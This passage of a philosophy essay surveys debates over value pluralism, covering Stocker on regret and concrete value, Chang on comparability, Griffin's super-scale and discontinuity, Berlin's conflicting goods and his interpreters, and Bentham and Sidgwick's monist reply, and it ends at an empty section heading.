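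Stocker replies that a difference of instance is not enough to make regret rational. Nobody could rationally regret seeing *Fargo* at one cinema because they missed exactly the same pleasure at another. Stocker thinks that if we regret Anna's loss, it is because each person is a separate source of value, so it matters who is pleased and not just how much pleasure there is. In Stocker's view, a theory that accepts this is already pluralist. Its pluralism may be hidden in the step from what is good to what is right, for example in a rule that lets parents give more weight to their own child's pleasure than to a stranger's.

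Hurka answers that we can explain a concern for who gets what more simply by counting equality as a second good, and that this concern has no bearing on a choice between one person's pleasures at different times. Hurka also thinks Stocker begs the question, because if allowing regret is enough to make a theory pluralist, it is trivial that only pluralists can allow regret. For Hurka, a theory is monist if it gives a single explanation of why all good things are good, which is close to Heathwood's test. By Hurka's test, a hedonist who regrets Anna's loss is still a monist, since Anna's pleasure and Ben's are both good because they are pleasures.

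Stocker's way of counting also produces a great many values. Johnson, who defends the argument from regret, notes that it threatens to "pulverize the good". Someone who has written the best paper they could may still regret not having written a different one. If every such regret requires a separate kind of good, there must be one for each unwritten paper. Hurka prefers a theory that explains the same regrets with a moderate number of goods, but Brook doubts that a simpler theory of value is any more likely to be true.

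Monists have more trouble when only one person is involved. Heathwood thinks that someone who chooses the pleasures of the beach over the pleasures of discussing philosophy could reasonably regret the choice, because the two pleasures are so different. The more alike the pleasures are, the more the case resembles the milkshakes. But McIntyre (1996) asks why a monist should care about the difference. Suppose a novel by Edith Wharton gives a reader more pleasure than a book of her short stories would have, and the reader regrets missing the pleasure of finishing a story in one sitting. It makes sense to miss that feature only if it is worth something, and then it looks like a second good. A monist could answer with Heathwood's suggestion that we have reason to want the good thing itself, not the property of being good. On this view, the reader misses a particular pleasure, which is good because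 it is a pleasure. This seems coherent, though pluralists have the easier explanation.

So regret doesn't prove that goods are plural, and even if it did, it wouldn't show that they lack a common unit. Stocker's explanation of regret requires only that the better of two days could contain no understanding, which is possible even if enjoyment and understanding trade at a fixed rate.

### Maximizing and concrete value

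Chang reports that Stocker, like Finnis and Wiggins, rejects maximizing because it means pursuing the greatest amount of value, and there is no such amount without a common unit. She replies that maximizing requires comparability but not a unit. Chang (1997) points out in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* that a maximizer's numbers need only represent the ranking of the options.

Stocker's own method makes this reply hard to reject. Anyone who can tell which option makes for a better-spent day can always choose it, and so maximize in the sense of choosing whatever ranks highest overall. (Weighing risks and adding value across persons still require more than a ranking.) But even this kind of maximizing requires slightly more than comparability in Chang's broad sense. Two careers that are on a par are comparable, but neither is at least as good as the other, so there is no best one to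 choose.

Stocker also has an objection to maximizing that would apply even if all goods shared a unit. *Abstract and Concrete Value* (1997) distinguishes the abstract judgment that one job is better than another from the concrete ways in which a job is good, such as what it allows someone to do and how it fits into their life. Stocker thinks that people can choose something because of the concrete ways in which it is good, without comparing it with anything else. In an example that Chang quotes, someone who is content with a good life turns down a job that would make it even better. Stocker thinks that this need not be a moral or rational failing, because the person's present life can justify staying by being good, without being better than the alternatives.

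Chang accepts that a reason for choosing something, such as a duty to one's family, need not itself be a comparison. But she thinks that every such reason gets its force from a background comparison, much as premises support a conclusion because of a rule of inference that is not itself a premise. For example, the fact that a dinner will be fun can justify going out instead of staying home to grade papers, but not if grading the papers would be much more fun.

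Stocker's job example is harder for Chang, because the contented person already knows that the other life would be better. Chang asks us to suppose that it would be better in every respect. Turning down the new job then looks difficult to justify, since even dominance, the most minimal pluralist ranking, places it higher. But most job offers aren't better in every respect, and Stocker's example doesn't require this one to be.

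Chang could also say that what matters to this person is having a good life, not the best one. She gives this kind of answer about someone who sells a house for $159,000 although another buyer would pay $169,000. If what matters to the seller is getting a reasonable amount, the two offers may be equally good in that respect, so the seller has chosen an option at least as good as the other. But this answer makes Chang's view very hard to refute, because almost any choice is best in some respect. She would also be granting much of what Stocker meant the example to show, namely that someone can reasonably aim at a good life without aiming at the best one.

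Chang also has a practical objection. Suppose tea and coffee are incomparable in taste, and a choice between incomparable drinks can be justified. Someone could then swap hot, fresh tea for coffee, and the coffee for lukewarm tea. Each swap is justified, but the person ends up with a drink they think is worse than the first. If a drink's being good is enough to justify choosing it, Stocker seems to allow both swaps. A defender of Stocker could say a sensible person would see where the swaps were leading and stop, but that person would be comparing the last cup with the first.

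### Conflicts that reason does not settle

Stocker does not think every conflict has a rational solution. Mason lists him with Bernard Williams and others who hold that at least some conflicts between values cannot be resolved, and that it is a mistake to expect otherwise. Stocker thinks many apparent conflicts disappear on closer inspection or are not serious, but he accepts that ethics need not always settle what people should do in those that remain.

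This is consistent with the account of synthesizing categories, since the question of which option makes for a better life may have no answer. But regret isn't a sign that a conflict can't be resolved. Stocker describes a parent who gives most of their free time to a sick child and regrets not dividing it more fairly between the child and his brother. The parent knows what to do even though the brother loses out.

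## Griffin: one scale without one supreme value

Stocker compares days and lives but sees no need to measure them. James Griffin is also a pluralist, but he wants to keep the language of amounts. People say that one life has more well-being than another, and utilitarians say we should produce as much of it as we can. In *Well-Being* (1986), Griffin argues that such talk makes sense without a supervalue, a single more basic value to which all the others reduce. It requires only a super-scale, a ranking that covers all the values that make a person's own life go better. Griffin calls these prudential values.

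### From desires to amounts

Griffin's list includes accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relations and the "components of human existence", which are autonomy, liberty and the basic capabilities people need to act. According to Anthony Skelton's encyclopedia entry *Griffin, James Patrick (1933- )* (2011), the theory behind the list is that a life goes well to the extent that it fulfils the person's informed desires. Griffin rejects hedonism because a bitter truth can be better for someone than a comfortable delusion.

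A desire is informed when it comes from an appreciation of what its object is like. The person must be free of logical errors, know the facts that matter, and have some insight and subtle enough concepts. The desire is fulfilled when its object comes about, even if the person never learns of it. One desire is stronger than another when it ranks higher in an ordering that reflects an appreciation of the objects, whether or not it feels more intense.

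Suppose someone who understands both friendship and idle amusement regards a year of close friendship as worth more to their life than a year of amusement, and doesn't just choose it. For Griffin, ranking the friendship higher in this way is what it means for it to have more prudential value. The ranking rests on what friendship and amusement are like, and the amounts of value come from the ranking. Bentham does the reverse, ranking the friendship higher because it contains more pleasure.

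A ranking of this kind need not include a unit of measurement. Jensen (2007), in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*, notes that Griffin was rather sceptical about measuring welfare on a scale where the distances between levels are meaningful. The word "scale" therefore suggests more than Griffin's argument establishes, since a ranking alone is not enough for weighing risks or adding welfare across persons.

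### Trumping and discontinuity

Most goods seem to trade against each other without limit. In Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), *Value Superiority*, the example is a traveller who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but would prefer Copenhagen if that trip were long enough. Griffin describes two ways in which values can fail to trade like this:

- A *trumps* B if any amount of A, however small, outranks any amount of B, however large.
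- A and B are *discontinuous* if enough of A outranks any amount of B. Griffin also counts cases where, once someone has enough of B, any amount of A outranks any further amount of B.

Griffin finds discontinuity more plausible than trumping. For example, fifty years with good relationships, some understanding of life and a chance to accomplish something might outrank any number of years barely worth living. Griffin calls both patterns forms of "incommensurability", a word he uses for many kinds of difficulty in comparing values. But in both, one thing clearly ranks above another, so neither involves incomparability.

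Two goods can be discontinuous and still share a common unit. Suppose the value of a life is *a* + 10*b*/(*b* + 1), where *a* is the amount of one good and *b* the amount of another. One unit of *b* is worth 5 and ninety-nine units are worth 9.9, but no amount of *b* is worth 10. Ten units of *a* therefore outrank any amount of *b*. Yet *a* does not trump *b*, because a single unit of *b* outranks a single unit of *a*, which is worth only 1. The formula makes every pair of lives comparable and measures both goods in a common unit, in which the first unit of *b* is worth five units of *a*.

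As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out, the superior good doesn't need infinite value for this to happen. Each extra unit of the lesser good can still add something, provided these contributions shrink towards zero fast enough. If the value of *b* were the square root of the number of units, each unit would still add less than the one before, but 144 units would be worth 12 and would outrank eleven units of *a*.

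### Without diminishing returns

A monist can accept that formula. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on value pluralism, Mason explains how a monist can appeal to diminishing marginal value, the tendency of each further unit of something to add less value than the last. People enjoy each further doughnut less, and the pleasure of eating may also add less to well-being as it gets boring. If that pleasure's total contribution to well-being levels off, some amount of another pleasure can outrank any amount of it, even though well-being is the only basic value. So if every discontinuity came from diminishing marginal value, discontinuities would be no evidence for pluralism.

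Griffin denies that all preferences rest on earlier judgements about how much value each thing contains. An informed person may prefer a certain amount of one thing to any amount of another, even if each unit of the other adds as much as the last. Someone might enjoy the thousandth cheerful tune as much as the first and still rank a life with deep friendships above a life with any number of tunes. Griffin calls this preference basic because it doesn't rest on such a judgement.

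Jensen argues that this position is unstable. Suppose that values add up. If one unit of A is not better than some number *q* of units of B, then two units of A are not better than 2*q* units of B, and so on, so no amount of A outranks every amount of B. Therefore, if enough of A does outrank every amount of B, a single unit of A must do so as well, and discontinuity implies trumping. If values don't add up, then any numbers that represent the ranking must set an upper limit on the value of B. Jensen concludes that further units of B have diminishing value. Griffin seems to be left with either trumping, which is less plausible, or the diminishing value that the basic preference was supposed not to need.

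A threshold with priority avoids both. Suppose we rank any life with at least eleven units of *a* above any life with fewer, and rank lives on the same side of this threshold by the sum *a* + *b*. Eleven units of *a* still outrank any amount of *b*, but there is no trumping, because eleven units of *b* outrank ten units of *a*. Nor does *b* have diminishing returns. However much *b* a person already has, an extra unit of it is worth as much as an extra unit of *a* that doesn't cross the threshold. Under the earlier formula, the tenth unit of *b* is worth only one eleventh of a unit of *a*.

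Jensen's proof that discontinuity becomes trumping doesn't apply here, because values don't simply add up. Ten units of *a* rank below eleven units of *b*, but if we add one unit of *a* to each side, the life that had ten crosses the threshold and ranks higher. If we number all the lives in order, the numbers for lives below the threshold still have an upper limit. But these numbers represent only the order, and we can always fit an endless series of equal steps into a finite stretch of the number line by drawing them smaller and smaller, in which case the shrinking gaps come from the numbering and not from *b*.

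The rule's drawback is the jump at the threshold. A life with slightly less than eleven units of *a* and a vast amount of *b* ranks below a life with exactly eleven units of *a* and no *b*. Griffin saw a related difficulty, which Mozaffar Qizilbash discusses in *On "Incommensurability," "Discontinuity," and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022). Fifty years with the best Rembrandts and Vermeers might rank below fifty-five years with only the rest of the Dutch school, which might in turn rank below sixty years with only the school's nineteenth-century revival. If every such step is an improvement, a long enough life of kitsch must be better than the life with the Rembrandts.

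Griffin answers that somewhere in the series the person stops appreciating beauty at all, and he compares the series to the sorites paradox of the heap. Qizilbash adds that "beauty" has borderline cases, so we shouldn't expect an exact point where this happens. Derek Parfit also thought that a century of ecstasy would be better for someone than an eternity of muzak and potatoes. But he denied that such arguments resemble the heap paradox, because removing a grain from a heap is supposed to make no difference, while each step in the series is supposed to make things better.

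Vagueness may make the jump hard to see, but it can't remove it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that there must be a jump in any finite series where everything is comparable and enough of the first item outranks any amount of the last. Somewhere in the series, enough of one item outranks any amount of the next, however slight the difference between the two. According to Jensen, Arrhenius takes this as a reason to reject such superiority wherever a series of this kind is possible, while Rabinowicz is willing to accept it between neighbours.

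Rabinowicz's attitude is reasonable when the superiority comes from a ceiling. If the total value of one good can approach but never reach 10, and that of another can approach but never reach 9.9, then enough of the first outranks any amount of the second, even though the ceilings are close. (Simon Knutsson notes that some people would not call this real lexical priority.) Superiority that comes from a threshold is harder to accept, because crossing the threshold outweighs any amount of the lesser good. Griffin has to hold that losing all appreciation of beauty is never a slight loss, even for someone who had only a little left.

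Griffin also thought discontinuity would probably carry over to adding value across persons. If so, a certain number of people living very well might be better than any number of people with lives barely worth living. That would block what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is always better. Jensen objects that if extra people at the low level add less and less value, the value of a person's life depends on how many others live at that level, and it is hard to see why concern for people's good would work that way. A threshold treats people at the low level alike, but it puts the interests of everyone below it after those of everyone above. That seems much harder to justify between different people than within one life, where the same person gains and loses.

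### Rough equality and its rivals

Discontinuity leaves no doubt about which option is better. In other cases, such as Raz's choice between law and the clarinet, a small improvement to one option doesn't settle which is better. In Parfit's example of a literary prize, the Novelist seems neither better nor worse than either of two poets, although the Second Poet is slightly better than the First.

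Griffin denies that prudential values are ever incomparable, and suggests that those that seem so may instead be roughly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values defines two things as roughly equal if neither is worse and something better than one need not be better than the other. A choice between roughly equal options can still be important. Sometimes the comparison is rough only because we know too little, and a better-informed judge could rank the options exactly. But Griffin and Parfit both think that in other cases the roughness lies in the things themselves.

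Philosophers have explained the prize example in several ways. Parfit later described the Novelist and the First Poet as imprecisely equal, and thought they would remain so even for someone who knew all the facts and used perfectly clear concepts. Chang would say they are on a par, which she doesn't regard as a loose kind of equality. On the vagueness view, which John Broome also defends, it is neither true nor false that the Novelist is better than the First Poet, and making the poet slightly better need not change that.

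Griffin's own position is unclear, since Qizilbash finds support in *Well-Being* both for treating rough equality as a distinct relation and for treating it as vagueness. If it is a distinct relation, the two poets are both roughly equal to the Novelist although one poet is better than the other, so roughly equal things can't all share a single point on the super-scale. If it is vagueness, the super-scale can be an ordinary ranking, though it is indeterminate which one.

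If two things are close in value, a significant improvement to one should make it better than the other. Qizilbash calls this the "mark of parity". Martijn Boot (2017), in *Problems of Incommensurability*, argues against explaining all hard cases as rough or imprecise equality. One of his cases is the choice between giving scarce health care to those who need it most and giving it to those who would benefit most. As Chrisoula Andreou reports Boot's view, even a considerable improvement to one option may fail to make it better than the other, in which case the two weren't even roughly equal. Andreou thinks such options may still be on a par.

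The earlier example of the four days shows how both patterns could arise. Day A has 3 units of enjoyment and 1 of understanding, and day B has 1 and 3. If any weight on enjoyment from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable, A becomes better than B once it has more than 4 units of enjoyment, so just over one extra unit is enough. If any weight from 0.1 to 0.9 is acceptable, A needs more than 19 units. Calling the two days "roughly equal" is natural when the range is narrow but strange when it is wide. Griffin would have to show that informed people's rankings never allow a range that wide.

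### Irreplaceable losses

In a later essay, *Incommensurability: What's the Problem?* (1997), Griffin argues that a loss can be irreplaceable even when the options are comparable. Suppose someone moves abroad to get treatment for a sick child and loses a close friendship. Nothing in the new country will replace that friend, but the person may still be right that moving was clearly better.

The two ideas are easy to confuse because people often say of an irreplaceable thing that "nothing could make up for it". This might mean that no other good supplies what the friendship supplied, which is true because it was that particular friendship. It might also mean that no gain elsewhere could make the life better overall, which is a claim about ranking and usually false. Griffin's super-scale requires only that the friendship have a place in a ranking of lives. It doesn't imply that people can swap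 the friendship for something of equal worth without losing anything.

### Whether worth to a life is a supervalue

Griffin describes the ultimate scale as one of "worth to one's life", but Mason finds it hard to see what kind of value this is. If it is the basic value, and understanding and enjoyment count only for what they contribute to it, then Griffin is a sophisticated monist. If it isn't, it may be a separate, prudential consideration that people fall back on when they can't decide by other values. That might be fine for art. Someone who can't say whether *Guernica* is better than *War and Peace* could hang the picture because it will impress friends. But Mason thinks it would be frivolous to settle a moral conflict that way.

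Griffin can answer the charge of monism as Stocker can, whose synthesizing categories face a similar charge. On Griffin's account, informed people rank understanding highly because of what understanding is, and its worth to a life consists in its place in that ranking. Its high rank is not a further property that makes it good.

But informed desire is a more serious candidate for the supervalue. If understanding, friendship and accomplishment are all good *because* informed people want them, then by Heathwood's test there is only one answer to what makes things good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Value Pluralism*, Mason classifies the view in *Well-Being* as monist at the deepest level, with the fulfilment of informed desire as its one basic value. Yet the main entry argues that Griffin's account of desire points away from monism. Griffin worried that desire theories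 become plausible "only by, in effect, ceasing to be desire accounts". Once a desire has to be informed, the features of its object, rather than the desire, seem to make the object good.

Suppose someone understands perfectly well what accomplishment is but isn't moved by it. Skelton reports that Griffin replies that accomplishment is valuable for everyone and that this person lacks understanding. On his view, individual differences affect only the balance among the goods. Autonomy, for example, might make someone so anxious that they would be better off without it, but it stays on the list of goods. Skelton finds it arbitrary to let individual differences settle the balance but not the list. Griffin's reply also makes it hard to say that desire gives accomplishment its value, since people's failure to desire it never counts against it. So Griffin can escape the charge of monism, but his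 theory then looks much like a list of objective goods. Mason thinks Griffin's later book *Value Judgement* (1996) is more clearly pluralist.

The charge of frivolity is partly mistaken. When the question is which life would be better for someone, prudential value is the covering value of the comparison, not an outside consideration brought in to break a tie. The charge has more force if the super-scale is also supposed to settle moral conflicts, such as whether to break a promise to help a stranger, because nothing in the ranking of a person's own goods shows how to do that.

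Griffin's later work doesn't rely on the scale in that way. Chang reports that in the 1997 essay, prudence is one of several things, along with legal and moral consensus, that can help to shape and extend moral norms when options are morally incomparable, which is very different from consulting one's own advantage whenever morality gives no answer. Griffin thus allows for moral incomparability while denying it among prudential values. In *Value Judgement*, as Skelton describes it, Griffin holds that people can't reliably calculate overall utility, and reasons from several moral norms instead. A norm of limiting damage favours turning a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, while a norm against intentionally killing the innocent forbids a surgeon to cut up one person to save five.

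Griffin rejects the choice between saying that informed people discover the super-scale and saying that they make it. If they discover it, some things must already be better than others before anyone ranks them, and the ranking is only evidence of this. If they make it, it is unclear how an informed person who is unmoved by accomplishment could be mistaken. In his view, to see something as an accomplishment that gives weight to a life is already to want it, so neither the understanding nor the desire comes first.

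That is more convincing for the list of goods than for their order. Two people with similar talents and temperaments could both see what is good about friendship and about accomplishment, yet disagree about how to rank a life rich in one against a life rich in the other. If one of them must be wrong, the order doesn't depend on their rankings. If neither is wrong, either each person has a separate scale, or the two lives are on a par and either ranking is permissible. The amounts, at least, are made, since Griffin defines them from the ranking.

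## Berlin: conflicts between values that no general ranking settles

Griffin thought a single ranking covers everything that makes a person's own life go better. Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford political philosopher and historian of ideas, denied that all values can be graded on one scale. He was thinking mainly of politics, where liberty, equality, justice and security compete. Most of what he wrote stops short of saying that nobody can make a reasoned choice between such values, though some readers take this to be his view and some of his remarks support them.

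### Ultimate ends and real loss

Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) began as a lecture in 1958 and is his most contested text, according to the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library. Most of it distinguishes negative liberty, freedom from interference by other people, from positive liberty, being one's own master. The last section attacks the belief that all genuine values must in the end be compatible. Berlin thinks this belief is dangerous, because people who expect a final harmony can justify almost any sacrifice to reach it. He also thinks it is false, because people pursue many ultimate ends for their own sake, and realizing some means sacrificing others.

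Berlin holds that sacrificing one value for another is a real loss even when it is right. If I give up some freedom in order to reduce inequality, a gain in justice may compensate for the loss, but I am still less free. Berlin objects to calling the result an increase in some other kind of freedom, such as "social" or "economic" freedom.

Berlin explained how he came to this view in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988. He had noticed that most Western thinkers shared three assumptions: every genuine question has exactly one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together. Reading Machiavelli made him doubt the third. Machiavelli thought that a state like the Roman Republic needs bold and proud citizens, and that people who live by Christian humility will be trampled on. Nobody can combine the two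 moralities, and Machiavelli offered no higher standard for choosing between them. Berlin concluded that "some among the Great Goods cannot live together", and called this a conceptual truth. Even with better institutions, nobody could be completely spontaneous and also plan everything carefully.

In a letter to the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, published in *More Explaining*, Berlin says that only some conflicts are impossible to remove. Someone may be unable to become both a first-class doctor and a splendid athlete, but if the only obstacle is a lack of resources, that could perhaps change.

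### Three claims

It is easy to run together three claims about values such as liberty and equality:

1. They are incompatible, meaning that no person or society can fully realize both.
2. They are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure.
3. No reasoned choice between them is possible when they conflict.

The first claim doesn't imply the second. Crowder (2017), in *The Philosophy of History*, points out that a monist can accept that values conflict and still think that one correct formula resolves every conflict. For example, a hedonist can agree that nobody can have the benefits of both married and single life, and then compare the two by the pleasure each brings. The second claim doesn't imply the first either, since a person can have good health and close friends even if no unit measures both. The second also doesn't imply the third, as lexical priority shows.

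Berlin clearly makes the first claim about some values. He also makes the second, since he writes that human goals are "not all of them commensurable". One of his reasons is weak. He says that if we could grade all values on one scale, we could make moral decisions with a slide rule and would not be free agents. But people can know which option is better and still be free to choose the other. His appeal to ordinary experience is more convincing. Crowder admits that this appeal doesn't prove pluralism, because someone might yet discover a formula that resolves every conflict, but he considers pluralism a safe bet because no one has found one in more than two thousand years.

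The third claim is hard to reconcile with much of what Berlin wrote. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* he says that an Egyptian peasant needs clothes or medicine more than personal liberty, and sooner. He also says that we make children go to school because ignorance is worse for them than the restraint needed to prevent it. Both examples compare liberty with something else. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* he asks how much of one value people should sacrifice to another, and answers that there is "no clear reply". But he adds that people can balance claims and reach compromises, because some claims have more force than others in concrete situations, and that "priorities, never final and absolute, must be established". He even suspects that utilitarian solutions do good more often than not. On a few matters, such as slavery and torture for pleasure, he allows no compromise.

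Some of Berlin's other remarks fit the third claim better. He thought clear-cut and certain answers were impossible in principle, even for wholly good and rational people. In 1988 he told the philosopher Henry Richardson that sometimes a conflict has no solution and one has to "plump in some existential fashion". Yet he strongly objected when a reviewer called him an anti-rationalist. He told Parekh that reason should do whatever it can, and that it is only sometimes powerless where people think it has power. So Berlin seems to accept the third claim for some conflicts between incommensurable values, but not all.

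### Gray's strong reading and Parfit's objection

The political philosopher John Gray reads Berlin as making something closer to the third claim. In *Isaiah Berlin*, Gray follows Raz in using "incommensurable" to mean incomparable, and concludes that people sometimes have to make radical choices without rational criteria. According to the Mises Review, Gray denies that this makes Berlin a relativist, because each option really is valuable, whichever one the person chooses.

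Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, objected that Gray confuses incommensurability with incomparability. Gray argued that if the values of different traditions are incommensurable, there can be no truth about whether one tradition or period is better than another. Parfit replied that two great artists from different traditions can be imprecisely equal while both are plainly better than a minor artist. Chang makes a similar argument with the example of Talentlessi, and the point also applies to moral comparisons.

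Parfit is right about the logic, but if Gray is using Raz's definition, his use of the word "incommensurable" is not itself fallacious. The passages on liberty and schooling suggest, however, that Berlin meant something different by it.

Gray has some evidence. Berlin, summarizing the philosopher Giambattista Vico with approval, says it is absurd to call Racine a better poet than Sophocles, because each belongs to a culture with its own values. But this implies only that neither poet is better, which could also be true if they were imprecisely equal in Parfit's sense.

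The passage also concerns whole cultures, which raises a separate problem. Bourke (2011), in *The Politics of Incommensurability*, argues that Berlin uses "pluralism" for two different theories. One is about goods that conflict when people choose, such as liberty and equality. The other is about societies with different outlooks. Bourke thinks that both Berlin and his followers keep mixing them up. The difference matters here because we have to decide how much liberty to give up for security, but nobody has to decide whether Homeric Greece was better than modern Europe. Someone could reasonably refuse to rank the two cultures and still think that most choices between liberty and security have a better and a worse answer. (Berlin told Parekh that he did not accept "radical pluralism", but he was rejecting the idea that each system of values is sealed off from the others. That is a different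 idea from the view that each good has its own kind of goodness.)

The political philosopher Michael Walzer reviewed Gray's book for The New York Review of Books in 1995. Walzer takes Berlin to mean only that no single scale ranks all values. He thinks Gray sets up a false choice between knowing what is right and deciding without grounds, since a person can have good reasons for a decision without conclusive ones. Walzer also notes that Gray's account later in the book is more balanced and allows for reasonable trade-offs between conflicting goods.

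Walzer's phrase "good reasons" could mean that the reasons favour one option, though not beyond doubt, or that there are good reasons for each option but none for preferring one to the other. Walzer mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man in occupied France who must either stay with his sick mother or join the Resistance. If the second reading fits him, he has no reason to prefer either course, but calling his choice "groundless" makes his position sound worse than it is, because his mother needs him and so does the Resistance.

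### Berlin and Williams reply to Crowder

In 1994 Crowder argued that pluralism gives no support to liberalism, though he later became less sceptical about pluralism in politics. If reason doesn't determine choices between incommensurable values, he wrote, a pluralist can always ask why we shouldn't choose the illiberal option. Berlin and Williams replied in *Pluralism and Liberalism* (1994) that Crowder had not made clear what reason was supposed to be unable to do.

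Berlin and Williams distinguish two senses of incommensurability. In the narrower sense, values have no common currency, such as the one utilitarians promise. In the wider sense, there is also no other general procedure for settling conflicts between them, such as a rule that one value always has priority over another (lexical priority). Berlin and Williams accept that some values are incommensurable in the wider sense, which goes beyond the definition of incommensurability as the lack of a common unit.

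They then separate two views about reason:

- Reason does not require that one of two values prevail in every conflict between them.
- In each particular conflict, there is nothing reasonable to be said about which value should prevail.

Berlin and Williams think it is obviously true that no general ranking settles every conflict between values, and obviously false that people cannot reason about which value should prevail in a particular case. Justice should often prevail over loyalty, but not always, and reasonable people can discuss which matters more in a given case and may come to agree. Crowder seemed to think that such a judgement must be a matter of taste, but Berlin and Williams see no reason why it should be less rational than a rule that justice always comes first. People who disagree about particular cases are at least as likely to disagree about the rule. Berlin and Williams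 accept that simple public rules are better for some questions of policy, but no mechanical procedure can pick out those questions.

This is a good answer to Crowder, but it denies only that all conflicts lack a reasoned resolution. Some still might, and Berlin says in his letter to Richardson that some do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that pluralists still disagree about whether incommensurability ever rules out a rational choice.

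Crowder has since accepted much of the reply. In 2017 he wrote that there can be decisive reasons for ranking incommensurable values in a particular context. For example, a judge at a trial should put justice before loyalty, while a parent watching their child play football should put loyalty first.

### Rankings that hold for one case

Someone making a single choice needs only a ranking that holds in that situation. Suppose one policy would give a city 3 units of liberty and 1 of security, and another would give it 1 of liberty and 3 of security. In peacetime, liberty has a weight of 0.7 and security 0.3, so the first policy scores 2.4 and the second 1.6. During a siege the weights are reversed, so the first scores 1.6 and the second 2.4. Each situation has a best policy and its own rate of exchange between the two goods, but there is no answer to whether liberty matters more than security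 in general. Berlin seems open to local rates like these, since he mentions in a letter to Parekh that a person might trade X for "Y + 2".

Someone might object that these verdicts add up to a general ranking. If justice should prevail for one judge, it should prevail for any other judge in exactly the same circumstances, so a complete list of circumstances with the right verdict for each would be a rule that covers every case. A pluralist can reply that we could write this list only after judging each case, so it wouldn't be a procedure for settling them. That seems right, but it brings Berlin closer to Griffin, who ranks whole lives and not friendship or accomplishment as such. Berlin denies that liberty, as an abstract value, always comes before equality, and this is compatible with a ranking of the bearers of value that people actually choose between.

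Ranking the outcomes within each situation isn't enough to order all possible outcomes in advance, because that also requires comparisons across situations. Suppose the city's rulers have to decide whether to risk a siege. They are choosing between a future in which one set of weights applies and a future in which the other does, and neither set covers comparisons between the two. They may still be able to judge which future is better, but the rankings they already have don't guarantee it.

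Some later interpreters take incommensurability in Berlin to mean that a conflict has more than one valid, rational solution. This reading is stronger than the claim that values lack a common unit, which leaves room for a single right answer, but weaker than the claim that no reasoned choice is possible, because reasons can still rule out most options. It fits Berlin's rejection of the assumption that every genuine question has exactly one true answer. If careful judgement always found a single right answer in context, as it seems to for Crowder's judge, that assumption would hold case by case. Berlin would then disagree with the monists only about whether there is a general method and whether all good things can be realized together. So if he wants to reject the assumption outright, he needs at least some conflicts like the one Sartre's young man faces.

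### How the argument for liberalism depends on the claim

Berlin thought that people value the freedom to choose so highly because they have to choose between ultimate ends. The political theorist William Galston developed this into an argument that people should be free to live as they choose, provided they don't harm others in certain ways, because goods are many and incommensurable. Richard Arneson rejects this argument in *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*, claiming that incommensurability is no reason to tolerate different ways of life and creates no presumption in favour of liberty.

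If goods are merely incompatible, somebody has to choose between them, but it doesn't follow that each person should choose for themselves. If goods also lack a common unit, a government may still be able to tell which option is better, as Berlin thinks it can when it makes children go to school. If no reasoned choice is possible, a government has no good reason to prefer one way of life to another, which looks more useful to a liberal. But the government also has no good reason to prefer liberty to order or tradition, which again raises Crowder's question about the illiberal option.

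Even a narrower version of the third claim, limited to ways of life, gives the liberal little support. If careers in law and music are incomparable, a would-be clarinettist whom the government assigns to law hasn't ended up with a worse career. If the government has wronged them, it is because being able to choose matters in itself. Berlin believed that it does, and told Parekh that the act of choosing is central to being human. But this is a further claim about the value of choice, and a monist who thought autonomy was the only good could make it too.

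Berlin and Williams answer that liberals need only a better case for liberty than their opponents have for the values that count against it. They don't need to show that liberty outranks everything else. Bourke doubts that pluralism can supply that better case, because a political programme has to set standing priorities among values and incommensurability makes those priorities hard to justify. Bourke calls this the "priority problem". Crowder later defends liberalism partly by appealing to historical context, suggesting that liberty became more valuable once modern industry had freed many people from worrying about survival. This is a reasoned ranking for particular circumstances, so a pluralist who makes the first two claims can accept it, but one who thinks that such values never allow a reasoned choice cannot.

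## The monist reply that one good makes adding up intelligible

Monists think they can explain how goods add up better than Berlin, who left people to weigh liberty against security one situation at a time, or Griffin, who got amounts of well-being only by ranking whole lives first. If pleasure is the only good, then "more good" means "more pleasure", and the greatest total good is a definite amount of something. It is much less clear what the total would be a total of if there are several irreducible goods.

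### Bentham's sum and Sidgwick's challenge

Jeremy Bentham gave detailed instructions for finding such a total. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he values a person's pleasure by how intense it is, how long it lasts, how likely it is, how soon it will come, and whether it tends to lead to more pleasure or to pain. To assess an act, we add up the pleasures it produces for one person and subtract the pains, do the same for everyone else it affects, and add the results. Bentham thought a judgement became more exact the closer it came to this procedure, though he did not expect anyone to follow it before every decision.

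Bentham denied that his method of adding up pleasures was new. He pointed out that buyers already pay more for an estate if they will own it sooner, for longer or with more certainty. But he admitted that the price doesn't reflect how intense the pleasures of ownership will be, because that depends on what each owner does with the land. So his example doesn't show that people measure intensity, which his method requires.

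In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick challenged pluralists to explain how they would weigh different goods without reducing them to one. He argued that someone who thinks truth, beauty and freedom are good in themselves still has to decide how far to pursue each, and when to stop because the pursuit is causing pain. Unless happiness is worthless, that requires a standard for comparing these goods with one another and with happiness. Sidgwick looked for a standard other than happiness and found none that he thought deserved serious consideration.

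He also argued that common sense already uses happiness as the standard, perhaps without noticing. People respect a branch of science roughly in proportion to how fruitful it is. When a branch comes under attack, as experiments on live animals did in his day, both sides argue about its benefits and harms. Even the pursuit of virtue can turn into a fanaticism that makes people miserable, and Sidgwick thinks most of us would then judge how far it should go by its effect on the general happiness.

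These examples show that happiness matters, but a pluralist who counts happiness as one good among several would expect all of them. The challenge itself is harder to answer. Stocker tries to meet it with synthesizing categories and Griffin with a super-scale, but neither gives instructions as definite as Bentham's.

### What the sum assumes

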